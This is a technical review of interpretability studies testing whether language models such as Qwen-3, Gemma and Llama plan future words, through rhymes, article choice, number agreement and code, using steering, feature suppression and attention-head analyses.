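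Patching a single head in Gemma-3-27B may have had no effect because the other four heads still delivered the old rhyme while the patched head delivered the new one. This explanation is simpler than compensation, which is probably not the whole reason. Three of the five heads are in layer 28, and heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of these three can respond to a change in another. The two heads in layer 30 could respond, as could later layers. Recording the outputs of the unpatched heads before and after the intervention would show how much each explanation contributes.

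### Why a head attended where it did

Lindsey and colleagues held Claude's attention weights fixed when they built their attribution graphs. An edge in these graphs can show what an attention head passed on, but the graphs don't show how the queries and keys produced the weights.

A feature can therefore be crucial to the rhyme without appearing in the graph. Suppose a feature at "starving" indicates that the line is nearly over and causes a head to attend to the newline. The feature doesn't directly add to the score of "rabbit", but without it the head would attend elsewhere and the stored word would not reach the end of the line. For the same reason, the graph can't show whether the head attends to the newline because "rabbit" is stored there or simply attends to all line breaks.

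The formula suggests a way to fill this gap. The match score is a product of two vectors, one from each position, so it can be divided among pairs of features. If the hidden state at the later position is approximately a sum of features f with strengths x, and the state at the earlier position a sum of features g with strengths y, then

match ≈ Σ x(f) y(g) M(f, g),

where the sum covers every pair and M(f, g) depends only on the two features and the head's query and key matrices. A large term would identify what had brought the two positions together, such as "line nearly over" at one and "end of line" at the other. If removing that pair reduced a match from 2.2 to 0.4 while the only competing position stayed at 0, the weight would fall from 0.90 to 0.60.

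To test their explanation of why Qwen-3 models look up the rhyme late, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the end-of-line features early. Most of the models then rhymed sooner, even though the first line was unchanged. This kind of intervention shows why a model retrieves the rhyme when it does, which neither attention weights nor a graph with fixed attention can show.

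## Choosing the article before the noun

In a couplet, several words separate the newline from the rhyme, and topic, grammar or late lookup can explain many of them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore began with sentences that have only one word between the prompt and the target, such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant".

"An" is correct only before a vowel sound. A financial topic makes "accountant", "auditor", "bookkeeper" and "banker" all more likely, but the first two take "an" and the other two take "a". Association with finance therefore gives no reason to prefer either article. To choose between them, the model needs information about the particular noun, or at least its first sound.

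It need not have settled on one noun, however. If an article and a noun are certain to come next, the correct probability is

P("an" | text) = Σ P(noun | text), summed over nouns that begin with a vowel sound.

Suppose a model gives "accountant" a probability of 0.45, "auditor" 0.10, "bookkeeper" 0.35 and "banker" 0.10. "An" then has a probability of 0.55, although no single noun reaches 0.5. A model can plan for a short list of words instead of a single word, as Claude does with "rabbit" and "habit".

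A correct "an" is not sufficient evidence that a model has represented the noun, because the model might have learned only that descriptions like this one usually precede "an". Researchers have to intervene to rule this out.

### Three tasks and their rarer forms

Hanna and Ameisen wrote three sets of sentences, each with a choice between two forms of a function word.

| Task | Example | Continuation | Examples |
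|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 353 with "a", 105 with "an" |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360, mostly with "are" |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | 223 with "el", 188 with "la" |

Each a/an prompt began with a completed example, such as one ending in "is a therapist", because the models otherwise tended not to write an article. A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall separately for "a" and "an". Recall here is the share of examples requiring a given form in which that form was the model's most likely next token.

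All the Qwen-3 models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The rarer forms depended on size:

| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero; the models always chose "a" | The models failed |
| 4 billion | Intermediate | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | Intermediate, but higher | Perfect |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Perfect |

Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions had higher recall of "an" than the instruction-tuned ones, but only the instruction-tuned versions reached high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because the a/an sentences resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning gives models more practice in arithmetic.

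The small models could do the subtraction, even though they failed to choose the right verb. Every model gave the right number after the correct verb, and the smaller ones usually gave it after the wrong verb too, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". But they may have done the subtraction only after writing the verb, so this does not show that they had the number in time to choose "is".

### Changing the features for the coming word

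Hanna and Ameisen traced feature circuits with transcoders to find out what the models represented before they wrote the article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at the token "is". They activated features that favour tokens beginning with "acc", which activated "say an" features.

The researchers then searched for such planned-word features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either raised the probability of the planned word (or its beginning) or had the planned word in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero on examples the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on examples it had got wrong.

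Setting the features to zero made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Almost all of the effect was on examples that required "an".

The choice of examples favours this outcome, since almost any disturbance tends to harm right answers and may improve wrong ones. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting random features to zero occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help. This makes the improvement from multiplying planned-word features the more convincing of the two results.

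Random features are still a lenient control, because most of them probably have nothing to do with nouns. Swapping one noun's features for another's is a stricter test. Hanna and Ameisen tried this in Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, with different measure words for horses, birds and paintings. Using ten sentences, they suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and amplified those for another's. The measure word changed to suit the new noun in about 20% to 52% of cases, with the rate rising with model size. This small experiment shows that the identity of the coming noun matters, which the random control cannot show.

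The number of active features helps explain why the smaller models fail. On "an" examples, the two smallest models had very few planned-word features. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had many when they answered correctly and notably fewer when they didn't, while the largest model had many either way. The middle-sized models seem to have learned the connection from noun to article but often represent the noun too weakly to use that connection, which would explain why amplification helped them.

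The Spanish task did not work. Recall of "la" rose with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and neither intervention had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen found few planned-word features to change, and some of those responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. They attribute this to Qwen-3's weaker Spanish. Yet the larger models chose "la" correctly in some cases, so they either did so without using the noun or represented the noun in a way the transcoders missed. The sentences may also offer a shortcut, as the octopus example begins with "El", which a model could copy.

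### Why "an" is better evidence than "a"

A model with no information about the coming noun should default to "a", because most English nouns begin with a consonant. If a researcher removes the features for "therapist", the model will probably still write "a".

An earlier investigation, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, illustrates how strong this default can be. Over about 10 million tokens, GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction about 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times. Even a well-calibrated model would make "an" its top prediction somewhat less often than the word occurs, since "an" beats "a" only when nouns starting with a vowel are together more likely than the rest. The investigation also found a single neuron that works much like a "say an" feature, by adding roughly the vector for "an" to the hidden state. In a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree, replacing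 "apple" with "lemon" made the model favour "a", and restoring that one neuron's activation recovered half of the lost preference for "an". Because the prompt contained "apple", this experiment tests the last step of choosing the article, not whether the model anticipates an unseen noun.

The null result on "a" examples therefore shows that the article did not depend on a representation of "therapist", not that the model lacked one. Without that dependence, these examples do not meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning. Their circuits support this interpretation. When a model correctly wrote "an", a larger share of the influence on its output passed through planned-word features than when it wrongly wrote "a". For nouns that take "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

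The effect of rarity is harder to isolate in the is/are task. The models had features for the number 1 more often than for larger numbers, so the examples with "is", the rarer verb, also had the most features to change. The models never failed on "are", so there were no wrong answers there on which to test amplification.

### Does "accountant" simply push "an"?

The intervention results can be explained without a step that works out which article the noun needs. The vector that an "accountant" feature adds to the hidden state might happen to resemble the vector for "an". Another mechanism could raise the probability of both articles wherever the grammar calls for one, and the resemblance would then make "an" more likely than "a".

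Hanna and Ameisen tested this with a direct-effects intervention. They changed the planned-word features as before but froze all the other features at their original values. The change could still reach the output directly, but it could no longer activate "say an".

In a hypothetical case, "a" scores 6 and "an" scores 5 without the "accountant" feature. The feature adds 0.3 to "an" directly and 1.5 through "say an". Together, these raise "an" to 6.8, so the model writes "an". Holding "say an" at the level it would have without the "accountant" feature leaves "an" at only 5.3, so the model writes "a".

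The effects were much weaker with the other features frozen. Setting planned-word features to zero did less harm, and multiplying them made the correct article less likely about as often as more likely. The features' direct effect therefore cannot account for most of the original effect, although it may contribute. In the Chinese experiment, direct effects were about half as large as the full ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features directly make the measure word more likely.

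They also amplified the planned-word features in fragments of children's stories. The models often went on to write the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is further evidence that the features do not promote articles directly. The main interventions measured only the article. This experiment shows that such features can also cause the models to write the noun, though in a different setting.

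A sceptic could describe the whole process as a learned association between a noun and its article, with one more step in it, and the evidence is compatible with that description. The process would still meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning, which requires only that the association run from a word the model has not yet written to the word it writes next.

### "An accountant" as a single unit

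Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then be no more remarkable than writing the first piece of any word that the tokenizer splits.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number much less plausibly form one unit. The model has to subtract 4 from 5 to choose the verb. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because "there is 1" is also a common sequence, and the direct-effects interventions, though weak on both tasks, were less weak on is/are than on a/an. The is/are task, which best answers the single-unit objection, is therefore somewhat more open to the objection about a direct push.

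Invented words provide better evidence that models can apply a general rule. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Using only words whose spelling and sound agree, they trained a classifier to predict from a token's initial vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound. The classifier was then correct on 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so the direction it learned represents sound and not just spelling.

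Kim and Lee next made up 500 token vectors that resembled those of real words and varied only the component along this direction. They put each invented token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and had the models continue the English translation after "I saw". As the component moved from consonant to vowel, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an", though the preference for "an" was weaker. The invented tokens were not in the training data, so the models could not have memorised an article and a noun as one unit.

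Because the invented token was already in the prompt, this test measures whether the model knows the rule, not whether it plans ahead. Kim and Lee also report that, for ordinary words, the model predicts the word after the article at the position where it chooses the article, and that the sound of the predicted word determines the choice. Their results suggest that small models can know the rule well enough. The smallest Qwen-3 models may instead lack an early representation of the noun, although the two studies used different models.

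### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested article choice further from the output. They paired nouns of the same kind that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one noun or the other. They also wrote neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Before each question, they put two worked examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", to show the form of the answer.

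For each ordered pair, they computed a steering vector from 13 questions per noun, using the same difference of averages as for rhymes. They tried adding it at the question mark and at the tokens just before and after it, and kept whichever position and layer worked best. The best position was usually the last word of the question, though for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions it was the question mark. The model still had to process the word "Answer" and a colon before it wrote an article.

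Steering towards "heart" made "heart" more frequent and shifted the articles from "an" to "a". Steering towards "eye" did the reverse. The articles moved in the expected direction in all 23 models. On neutral questions the target noun appeared quite reliably, but on questions that strongly suggested the other noun, steering restored the target noun to only a fraction of its normal frequency. Maar and colleagues infer that the answer is probably spread over several positions and layers.

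These models include some with only about 1 billion parameters, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models never chose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's sentences. The two findings are compatible because Maar and colleagues measured a change in frequency, which can happen even when a model performs unreliably. They also kept only the suggestive questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and their prompts gave an example of each article.

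The vector in this experiment may carry a topic instead of a chosen word, as in the "night" and "light" test. It may also contain information about the articles themselves. On the neutral question about an endangered mammal, steering towards "a" would rule out "elephant" and leave "whale" as a natural answer, so the article could be changing the noun. Inserting the article by hand, without steering, would show how much of the change in nouns is due to the article.

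### Agreement with a number

Maar and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a small experiment on Gemma3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer beginning "Now there", which the model should continue with "are 3". The researchers used 40 questions with the answer 1 and 40 with the answer 3, held out ten of each for testing, and steered the model at the question mark towards the other answer.

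| Outcome | Original answer 1 | Original answer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verb without steering | 97.5% | 100% |
| Correct number without steering | 98.4% | 100% |
| Other verb after steering | 52.8% | 9.4% |
| Other number after steering | 0% | 9.0% |

Steering had a much stronger effect on the question about the keys than on the average question. After steering, the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. If this question was among the ten used for testing, it alone would account for nearly all of the 9.4% average.

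Maar and colleagues then added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". The verb therefore does not explain why steering changed the number, so the vector must carry information about the answer itself. They take this as evidence that the model represents the number and uses it to choose the verb.

The control supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because the vector could influence the number and the verb separately. When the original answer was 1, steering changed the verb in more than half the cases and never changed the number to 3. The steered number may have affected the verb before the model recomputed the original number from the question, or the vector may have changed the verb independently of the number.

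Maar and colleagues describe this as planning several tokens ahead. The number does come several tokens after the question mark, but it directly follows the verb that has to agree with it, just as "accountant" follows "an".

### Foresight within one forward pass

When the noun comes right after the article, the model doesn't need to store it. The earlier version of Hanna and Ameisen's paper was titled *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which describes the a/an mechanism well. While the model processes "is", features for the noun activate "say an" at the same position and in the same forward pass. After writing "an", the model can work out "accountant" again from the description.

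For the same reason, writing the intended noun after the wrong article is ambiguous evidence of planning. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30 to 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a strong plan for the word can override the grammar. But "handles financial records" points to an accountant whichever article follows it, so the model could have chosen the noun after the article, without having planned it.

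The article experiments show that a representation of a coming word can change the word before it, most clearly in the larger Qwen-3 models and when the correct form is the rarer one. They are much weaker evidence that a model can keep representing a target word while it writes a whole line. A simple rule links each noun to one of two article forms, but no comparable rule links "rabbit" to the words before it in the line, "His hunger was like a starving".

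## Whether a distant target changes the words that lead to it

English grammar links a noun to its article, so researchers know in advance which article a planned noun should produce. They can't make a similar prediction for a line of verse, because many different words could lead up to "rabbit". If a model writes words that suit a rabbit, it may have prepared for "rabbit", or the whole line may share a topic with it. The lines Claude wrote after Lindsey and colleagues injected a new ending fit either explanation.

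Rhyme families help to separate planning from association. "Night", "kite", "bite" and "polite" rhyme but have unrelated meanings, so a topic may favour one or two of them but is unlikely to favour the whole family. If researchers count any word with the right sound as a success, and use many first lines and several families, staying on topic should raise the success rate much less than preparing for the sound. It may still raise it a little, since a couplet about darkness makes "night", "light" and "bright" all more likely.

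### Completing the second line without the first

In their regeneration test, Maar and colleagues took 1,000 second lines per model for each of their ten rhyme families. They deleted the first line, so that the text gave no reason to rhyme, and had the model replace the last word of the second line. The regeneration rate is the share of new words in the deleted line's rhyme family.

Words from some families turn up often whatever the line, so the researchers estimated chance by measuring how often the new word belonged to one of the other nine families. Let r(f, g) be the share of lines written for family f that the model now completes with a word from family g. The regeneration rate is the average of r(f, f), and the chance level is the average of r(f, g) over pairs where g differs from f. If the lines carried no information about their rhyme, r(f, g) would depend only on g, and the two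 averages would be equal. A common family therefore doesn't inflate the result, as long as every family has equal weight in the averages.

All 23 models, including the smallest at 1 billion parameters, scored above chance. The result changed little when Maar and colleagues kept only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model, so it does not depend on how the models split rhyming words into tokens.

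They repeated the test on lines the models wrote under steering, with a first line from one rhyme family and a steering vector for another. The new rhyme returned about as often as the original rhyme had in unsteered lines. This is better evidence than the unsteered result, because any topic from the first line would, if anything, favour the old rhyme. But the steering vector could add its own topic if many of the lines used to make it shared one. One steered line ends "bathed in golden light", where "golden" fits the meaning of "light", not its sound.

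A model can also have a high regeneration rate without preparing for the rhyme. Suppose it never chooses words to set up a rhyme, but at every step slightly favours words that rhyme with the first line. It will tend to end the line wherever one of those words fits, such as "night" after "through the day and". If "night" is then deleted, the model will probably write it again because it fits the remaining words so well, even though the model wrote "day and" for other reasons. Steering doesn't remove this problem, since a steered model could also end the line wherever a rhyming word fits.

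Other measurements by Maar and colleagues concern the middle of the line. They ran the model over its own unsteered second lines, with and without steering, and counted the positions where the most likely next token changed. They also counted positions where the two sets of predictions differed by more than 1 in KL divergence, which is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p and q are the probabilities of each token w in the two runs. In one line by Gemma 3 27B, steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely second word from "it" to "all", although the divergence there was still below 1. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally had more affected positions.

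Steering can therefore influence a word long before the rhyme, but this does not necessarily help the model rhyme. Among the couplets where models rhymed reliably, earlier changes were not associated with better rhyming, and sometimes the model wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line's natural end. Combining the two tests would be more informative. Researchers could keep only the first half of a steered line, delete the couplet's first line, and let the model finish. If the new rhyme still appeared more often than chance, the early words would have contributed to it, and the result could not be explained by the model ending the line at a convenient word.

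### Exchanging original and steered lines in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested the same idea on Qwen-3 and came to a more negative conclusion. Each model completed 985 first lines on 43 topics, taking the most likely token at every step. In the couplets that rhymed, they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line towards another couplet's rhyme and had the model write the second line again, so they could compare the two versions.

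Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, complete each one. If the earlier words of the steered line had been adapted to the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line, but it did about equally well from both. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did slightly better from the steered line, as backward planning predicts, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is absent.

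Hanna and Ameisen also switched the steering off and found that the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 100% of cases from the original line and in about 60% from the steered one. The first figure is high because they had selected couplets that rhymed, and a model that always takes the most likely token will repeat its earlier choice when it reads the same text. The gap is therefore not good evidence that the original line suits its own rhyme better.

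Steering still changed the words, despite the negative result. Hanna and Ameisen counted the tokens that the original and steered lines shared before they first differed. For comparison, they had the unsteered model draw its words at random according to their probabilities. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering made the lines diverge sooner than random drawing did. In the two smallest models, it made no more difference than random drawing.

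The rhyme features in the larger models can affect words well before the rhyme without making those words better suited to it. Amplifying the features to seven times their normal strength may disturb the early words in ways unrelated to the rhyme. Amplifying unrelated features by the same amount would show how much of the change comes from this disturbance.

### Evidence for late lookup

In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the larger Qwen-3 models look up the rhyme only when features indicate that the second line is about to end. This would explain why that line's early words do not lead up to the rhyme.

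To test this account, they defined two sets of features by the texts that activate them most strongly. A feature counts as end-of-line if a line break follows immediately in at least seven of its top ten texts, and as near-end if the break comes two to four tokens later. The experiments used couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, so the rhyming rate without intervention was 100%.

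| Intervention | Effect in models larger than 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Amplify end-of-line features early in the second line | The line ends too soon |
| Suppress them once the second line has rhymed | The line continues far past its normal end |
| Suppress them at the end of the first line | Under 20% of second lines rhyme |
| Suppress near-end features throughout the second line | Under 20% of second lines rhyme |
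| Redirect five attention heads away from the end of the first line | The rate is 20 to 30 points higher than with near-end features suppressed, but far below 100% |

Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line left the rhyme sounds in place, yet the models mostly failed to rhyme, probably because attention heads use these features to find the right place in the first line. The effect of suppressing near-end features could have a simpler explanation, since a model that doesn't detect the approaching end of a line would have nothing to prompt a rhyme there. The last experiment in the table is better evidence because it changes only attention. In it, Hanna and Ameisen identified the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line dropped most when they suppressed the near-end features, then moved that attention to the first token of the text.

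Amplifying the near-end features early made the larger models rhyme sooner and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". These features therefore seem to control when the model retrieves the rhyme. If so, the rhyme sound in the couplet about fury could have influenced "shadows" but probably not "Hope flickers", which the model wrote before retrieving the rhyme.

### Why the two tests disagree

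The regeneration test showed preparation in every model, but exchanging lines showed almost none. The studies differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 series | Five Qwen-3 models, up to 14 billion parameters |
| How they changed the rhyme | Added the average difference between two rhyme families | Suppressed and amplified individual rhyme features |
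| Success of steering | Close to the normal rhyming rate in almost all models | About 40% in the larger models, against a normal rate of about 60% |
| First line during completion | Deleted | Present |
| Steering during completion | Off | On |
| Standard of comparison | How often other rhyme families occur | The model's own unsteered line |

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues also found regeneration above chance in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

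The interventions may explain part of this result. Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for finding rhyme features finds only some of them, so some features of the old rhyme probably remained active. If both rhymes influenced the model, it might not write words that lead to either. The comparison also seems to include lines where steering failed to produce the new rhyme, and one wouldn't expect the earlier words in those lines to favour it.

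The measures differ even more. With the first line deleted and no steering, only the words of the second line can favour a rhyme, so even a slight preference is detectable. When Hanna and Ameisen had the model complete a line, the steering supplied the new sound, and the old one was still in the first line. The model always took the most likely word, so a better context affected the result only if it changed which word was most likely. Suppose steering succeeds by a wide margin in four couplets out of ten and fails by a wide margin in the other six. A context that makes the new rhyme twice as likely might then leave the success rate at 40% in both conditions.

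On the other hand, a model can pass the regeneration test through small effects that many people would not call planning. It passes if it looks up the rhyme sound shortly before the end of the line and chooses "day and" to write "night", or if it stops at a convenient place. Both results are therefore compatible with models that adapt only the last few words of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme also have most of their effect towards the end of the line. Gemma-3-27B may be different, since Ma and Rui found that it stores the rhyme at the newline, but it could still wait until near the end of the line to use it.

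Applying the regeneration test to the lines from the Qwen-3 experiment would answer much of this question. If the model, without the first line or steering, produced the new rhyme more often after the steered lines than after the original ones, then the steering in the earlier comparison probably hid how the wording of the steered lines prepared for that rhyme.

### Steering a story towards a word

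Even if Qwen-3 models don't prepare whole lines, they may prepare short phrases. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether features like the one that favours "night" just before the model writes "in the night" could produce suitable phrases outside verse, in text that gave the model no reason to prepare for the word.

They took fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from simple children's stories and had each model continue the stories with a word's features amplified to three, five or seven times their original strength. For each model, they used the ten words with the most such features. In one story, a girl called Mia goes for a walk and sees a cat. Without steering, the model wrote that she started to follow it. With the "night" features amplified, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying the features for "dream" often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

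A continuation had to contain the target word, make sense up to that word, and include earlier words that had changed to fit it. A program checked for the target word. A Claude model judged whether the text made sense. It agreed with the researchers on 80 of 100 examples, and most of its errors were accepting text that made no sense. Hanna and Ameisen judged whether earlier words had changed to fit the target by reading 100 continuations per model themselves, after removing any that matched the unsteered text up to the target word.

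Larger models wrote the target word more often, and more of their coherent continuations showed adaptation, but coherence did not improve with size. Even for the best model, which has 14 billion parameters, only 10% of continuations met all three requirements.

The trend in adaptation is harder to interpret than the overall 10%. In any sensible sentence containing "dream", the earlier words have to make the word fit, so selecting coherent continuations that contain it already favours those with a suitable context. A useful control would be unsteered sentences that happen to contain the same words. If readers who didn't know which sentences were steered saw just as much adaptation in both sets, we could infer little about the features from the phrases.

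The examples suggest a simple mechanism. "In the night" and "recurring dream" are familiar word sequences, and a model could favour the beginning of a sequence that ends in the target. Hanna and Ameisen propose something similar, though they stress that they are uncertain. This would be association in reverse, from a later word to an earlier one, and it would meet their backward condition over one or two words. It wouldn't help much with a whole line, for which the model has no familiar sequence to follow. Hanna and Ameisen also found these features in only a small minority of couplets.

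### Planning and improvisation in Gemma 2 2B

The experiments so far changed a rhyme or a word that researchers had chosen in advance. Nainani and colleagues instead searched for any later token that a model might be preparing. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and applied their two criteria, future-token encoding and precursor influence. Testing every feature at every layer and position would take millions of runs for a single prompt, so they narrowed the search in steps:

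1. They collect the features that matter most for the next token, until these features alone recover at least 60% of the original prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position.
2. They keep the features that favour a token the model writes later, and group those that favour the same token at the same place. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They suppress each group, let the model write on, and keep the groups that have precursor influence on the target.
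4. For each group that passes, they work backwards to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the target.

If suppressing a feature changes the target only when they do it immediately beforehand, they classify the case as improvisation.

Given the first line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version of the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both criteria at any word before "habit". In the circuit for "habit", Nainani and colleagues found one group of features that responded to sounds such as "et" and another that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that favour "habit" had an effect only at the last step. "Crunchy" fits this account well, since it suits a carrot but doesn't set up "habit".

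Maar and colleagues nevertheless found regeneration above chance in the same model. Both results can be right. Nainani and colleagues tested a single couplet, and because they required a particular word as the target, they would have missed a stored sound that slightly shaped the line. Their result agrees with that of Jacopin, who changed the newline's hidden states in Gemma 2 2B and found no significant effect on the rhyme.

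For programming, the researchers took 60 basic Python problems that the instruction-tuned model solved correctly. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one problem, the program must form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The model's solution begins with "digits.sort()", which puts the digits in order. Features favouring "sort" were already active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed them, the model began with "max" instead and wrote a program that only finds the largest single digit. The later word seems to stand for a whole approach to the problem, since suppressing its features changed the program from the first word.

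Another of their examples is much weaker. The program has to find the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues report that the model opened the first bracket because it was already planning the "2" in (n + 2), and they trace this plan back to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But the hidden state at "find" depends only on the text up to that word, which doesn't yet mention tetrahedral numbers, so a feature there cannot represent a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature still made the model write a wrong solution, which shows that a disturbance can easily pass the test for precursor influence.

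Their appendix also gives the suppressed token in this example as "1" instead of "2". Unless this is a misprint, the case should count as "can't say" under their rules, because the program written so far already contained a "1".

Topic is also a problem in the programming examples. One task is to sort a list by the second value in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. Features favouring "1" were active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket and left the rule out. The features might represent the "1" the model is about to write. They might instead represent the word "second" in the instruction, in which case suppressing them made the model lose part of the task. Code has no equivalent of a rhyme family that would help distinguish these explanations.

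### What instruction tuning changes

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 classified problems to the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been randomly distributed among the 24 problems, all six would have been on planning problems only about 1% of the time. But the planning problems may be harder, in which case a weaker model would fail on them whether or not it planned.

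On the tetrahedral numbers problem, features in the base model favoured both "2" and a minus sign, and the model wrote a wrong formula containing the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. On the largest-number problem, the base model favoured "max" and never sorted the digits. The tuned model made the same mistake when the researchers suppressed "sort". They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between targets that the base model can already represent.

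This conclusion is reasonable for the largest-number problem, but it rests on only two detailed cases, and one of them has the difficulties described above. The researchers also studied both versions with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, so they may have missed features that instruction tuning created. Their finding fits the rhyme experiments, where steering also affected base models, though usually less strongly than their instruction-tuned versions.

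### Counting down to a word in the prompt

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies a task in which the prompt supplies the target: "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." In verse and code, by contrast, the model has to come up with the target itself. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model used in the study, almost always hits the requested length for sentences of up to ten words. At 24 words, its median error is still less than four words.

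The model can look up "telescope" at any point, so Dunefsky and colleagues studied how it determines when to write the word. They paired prompts that asked for sentences with the same last word but different lengths, such as 6 and 10 words. They kept only pairs for which the model's two sentences began with the same five words, and cut the longer sentence off after those five. Then they replaced the hidden state at "-word" in the prompt for the longer sentence with the one from the prompt for the shorter sentence. From about layer 4 to layer 18, this greatly raised the score of "telescope" as the sixth word. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, so the length information must have reached later positions by then.

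Three attention heads in layer 18 do most of this reading. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third just before the end. Their combined output grows steadily and peaks right before the target length in both short and long sentences, so these countdown heads track how much of the sentence is left. Dunefsky and colleagues identified the heads by the size of their output and did not report what happens to the sentence when they are disabled.

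The same heads seem to work when the prompt doesn't mention a length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, each between a pair of quotation-like marks, followed by a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, although the longer strings were still in the text. The closing mark stores a length much as the newline in Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme. Dunefsky and colleagues also searched a large collection of text with probes made from the heads' output and found similar activity near the end of tweets, table cells and lines of haiku.

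Whether this counts as planning depends on what we consider the target. The model represents a future event, the end of the sentence, and that representation influences when it writes "telescope". This resembles forward planning, but the model stores and tracks a position. The word itself comes from the prompt, so Nainani and colleagues would classify such a case as "can't say".

The experiment provides no evidence of backward planning, because the researchers deliberately chose sentences with the same opening words for both lengths. A ten-word sentence that ends naturally in "telescope" presumably needs some preparation, if only a phrase such as "through her new", but those words could also come from the topic of telescopes and stars. A direct test would be to change the stored length halfway through a sentence and let the model continue. If the change cut the remaining words from six to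 three, a model that prepares for the target would switch to a phrase that could end in "telescope" sooner, rather than break off and insert the word where it didn't fit.
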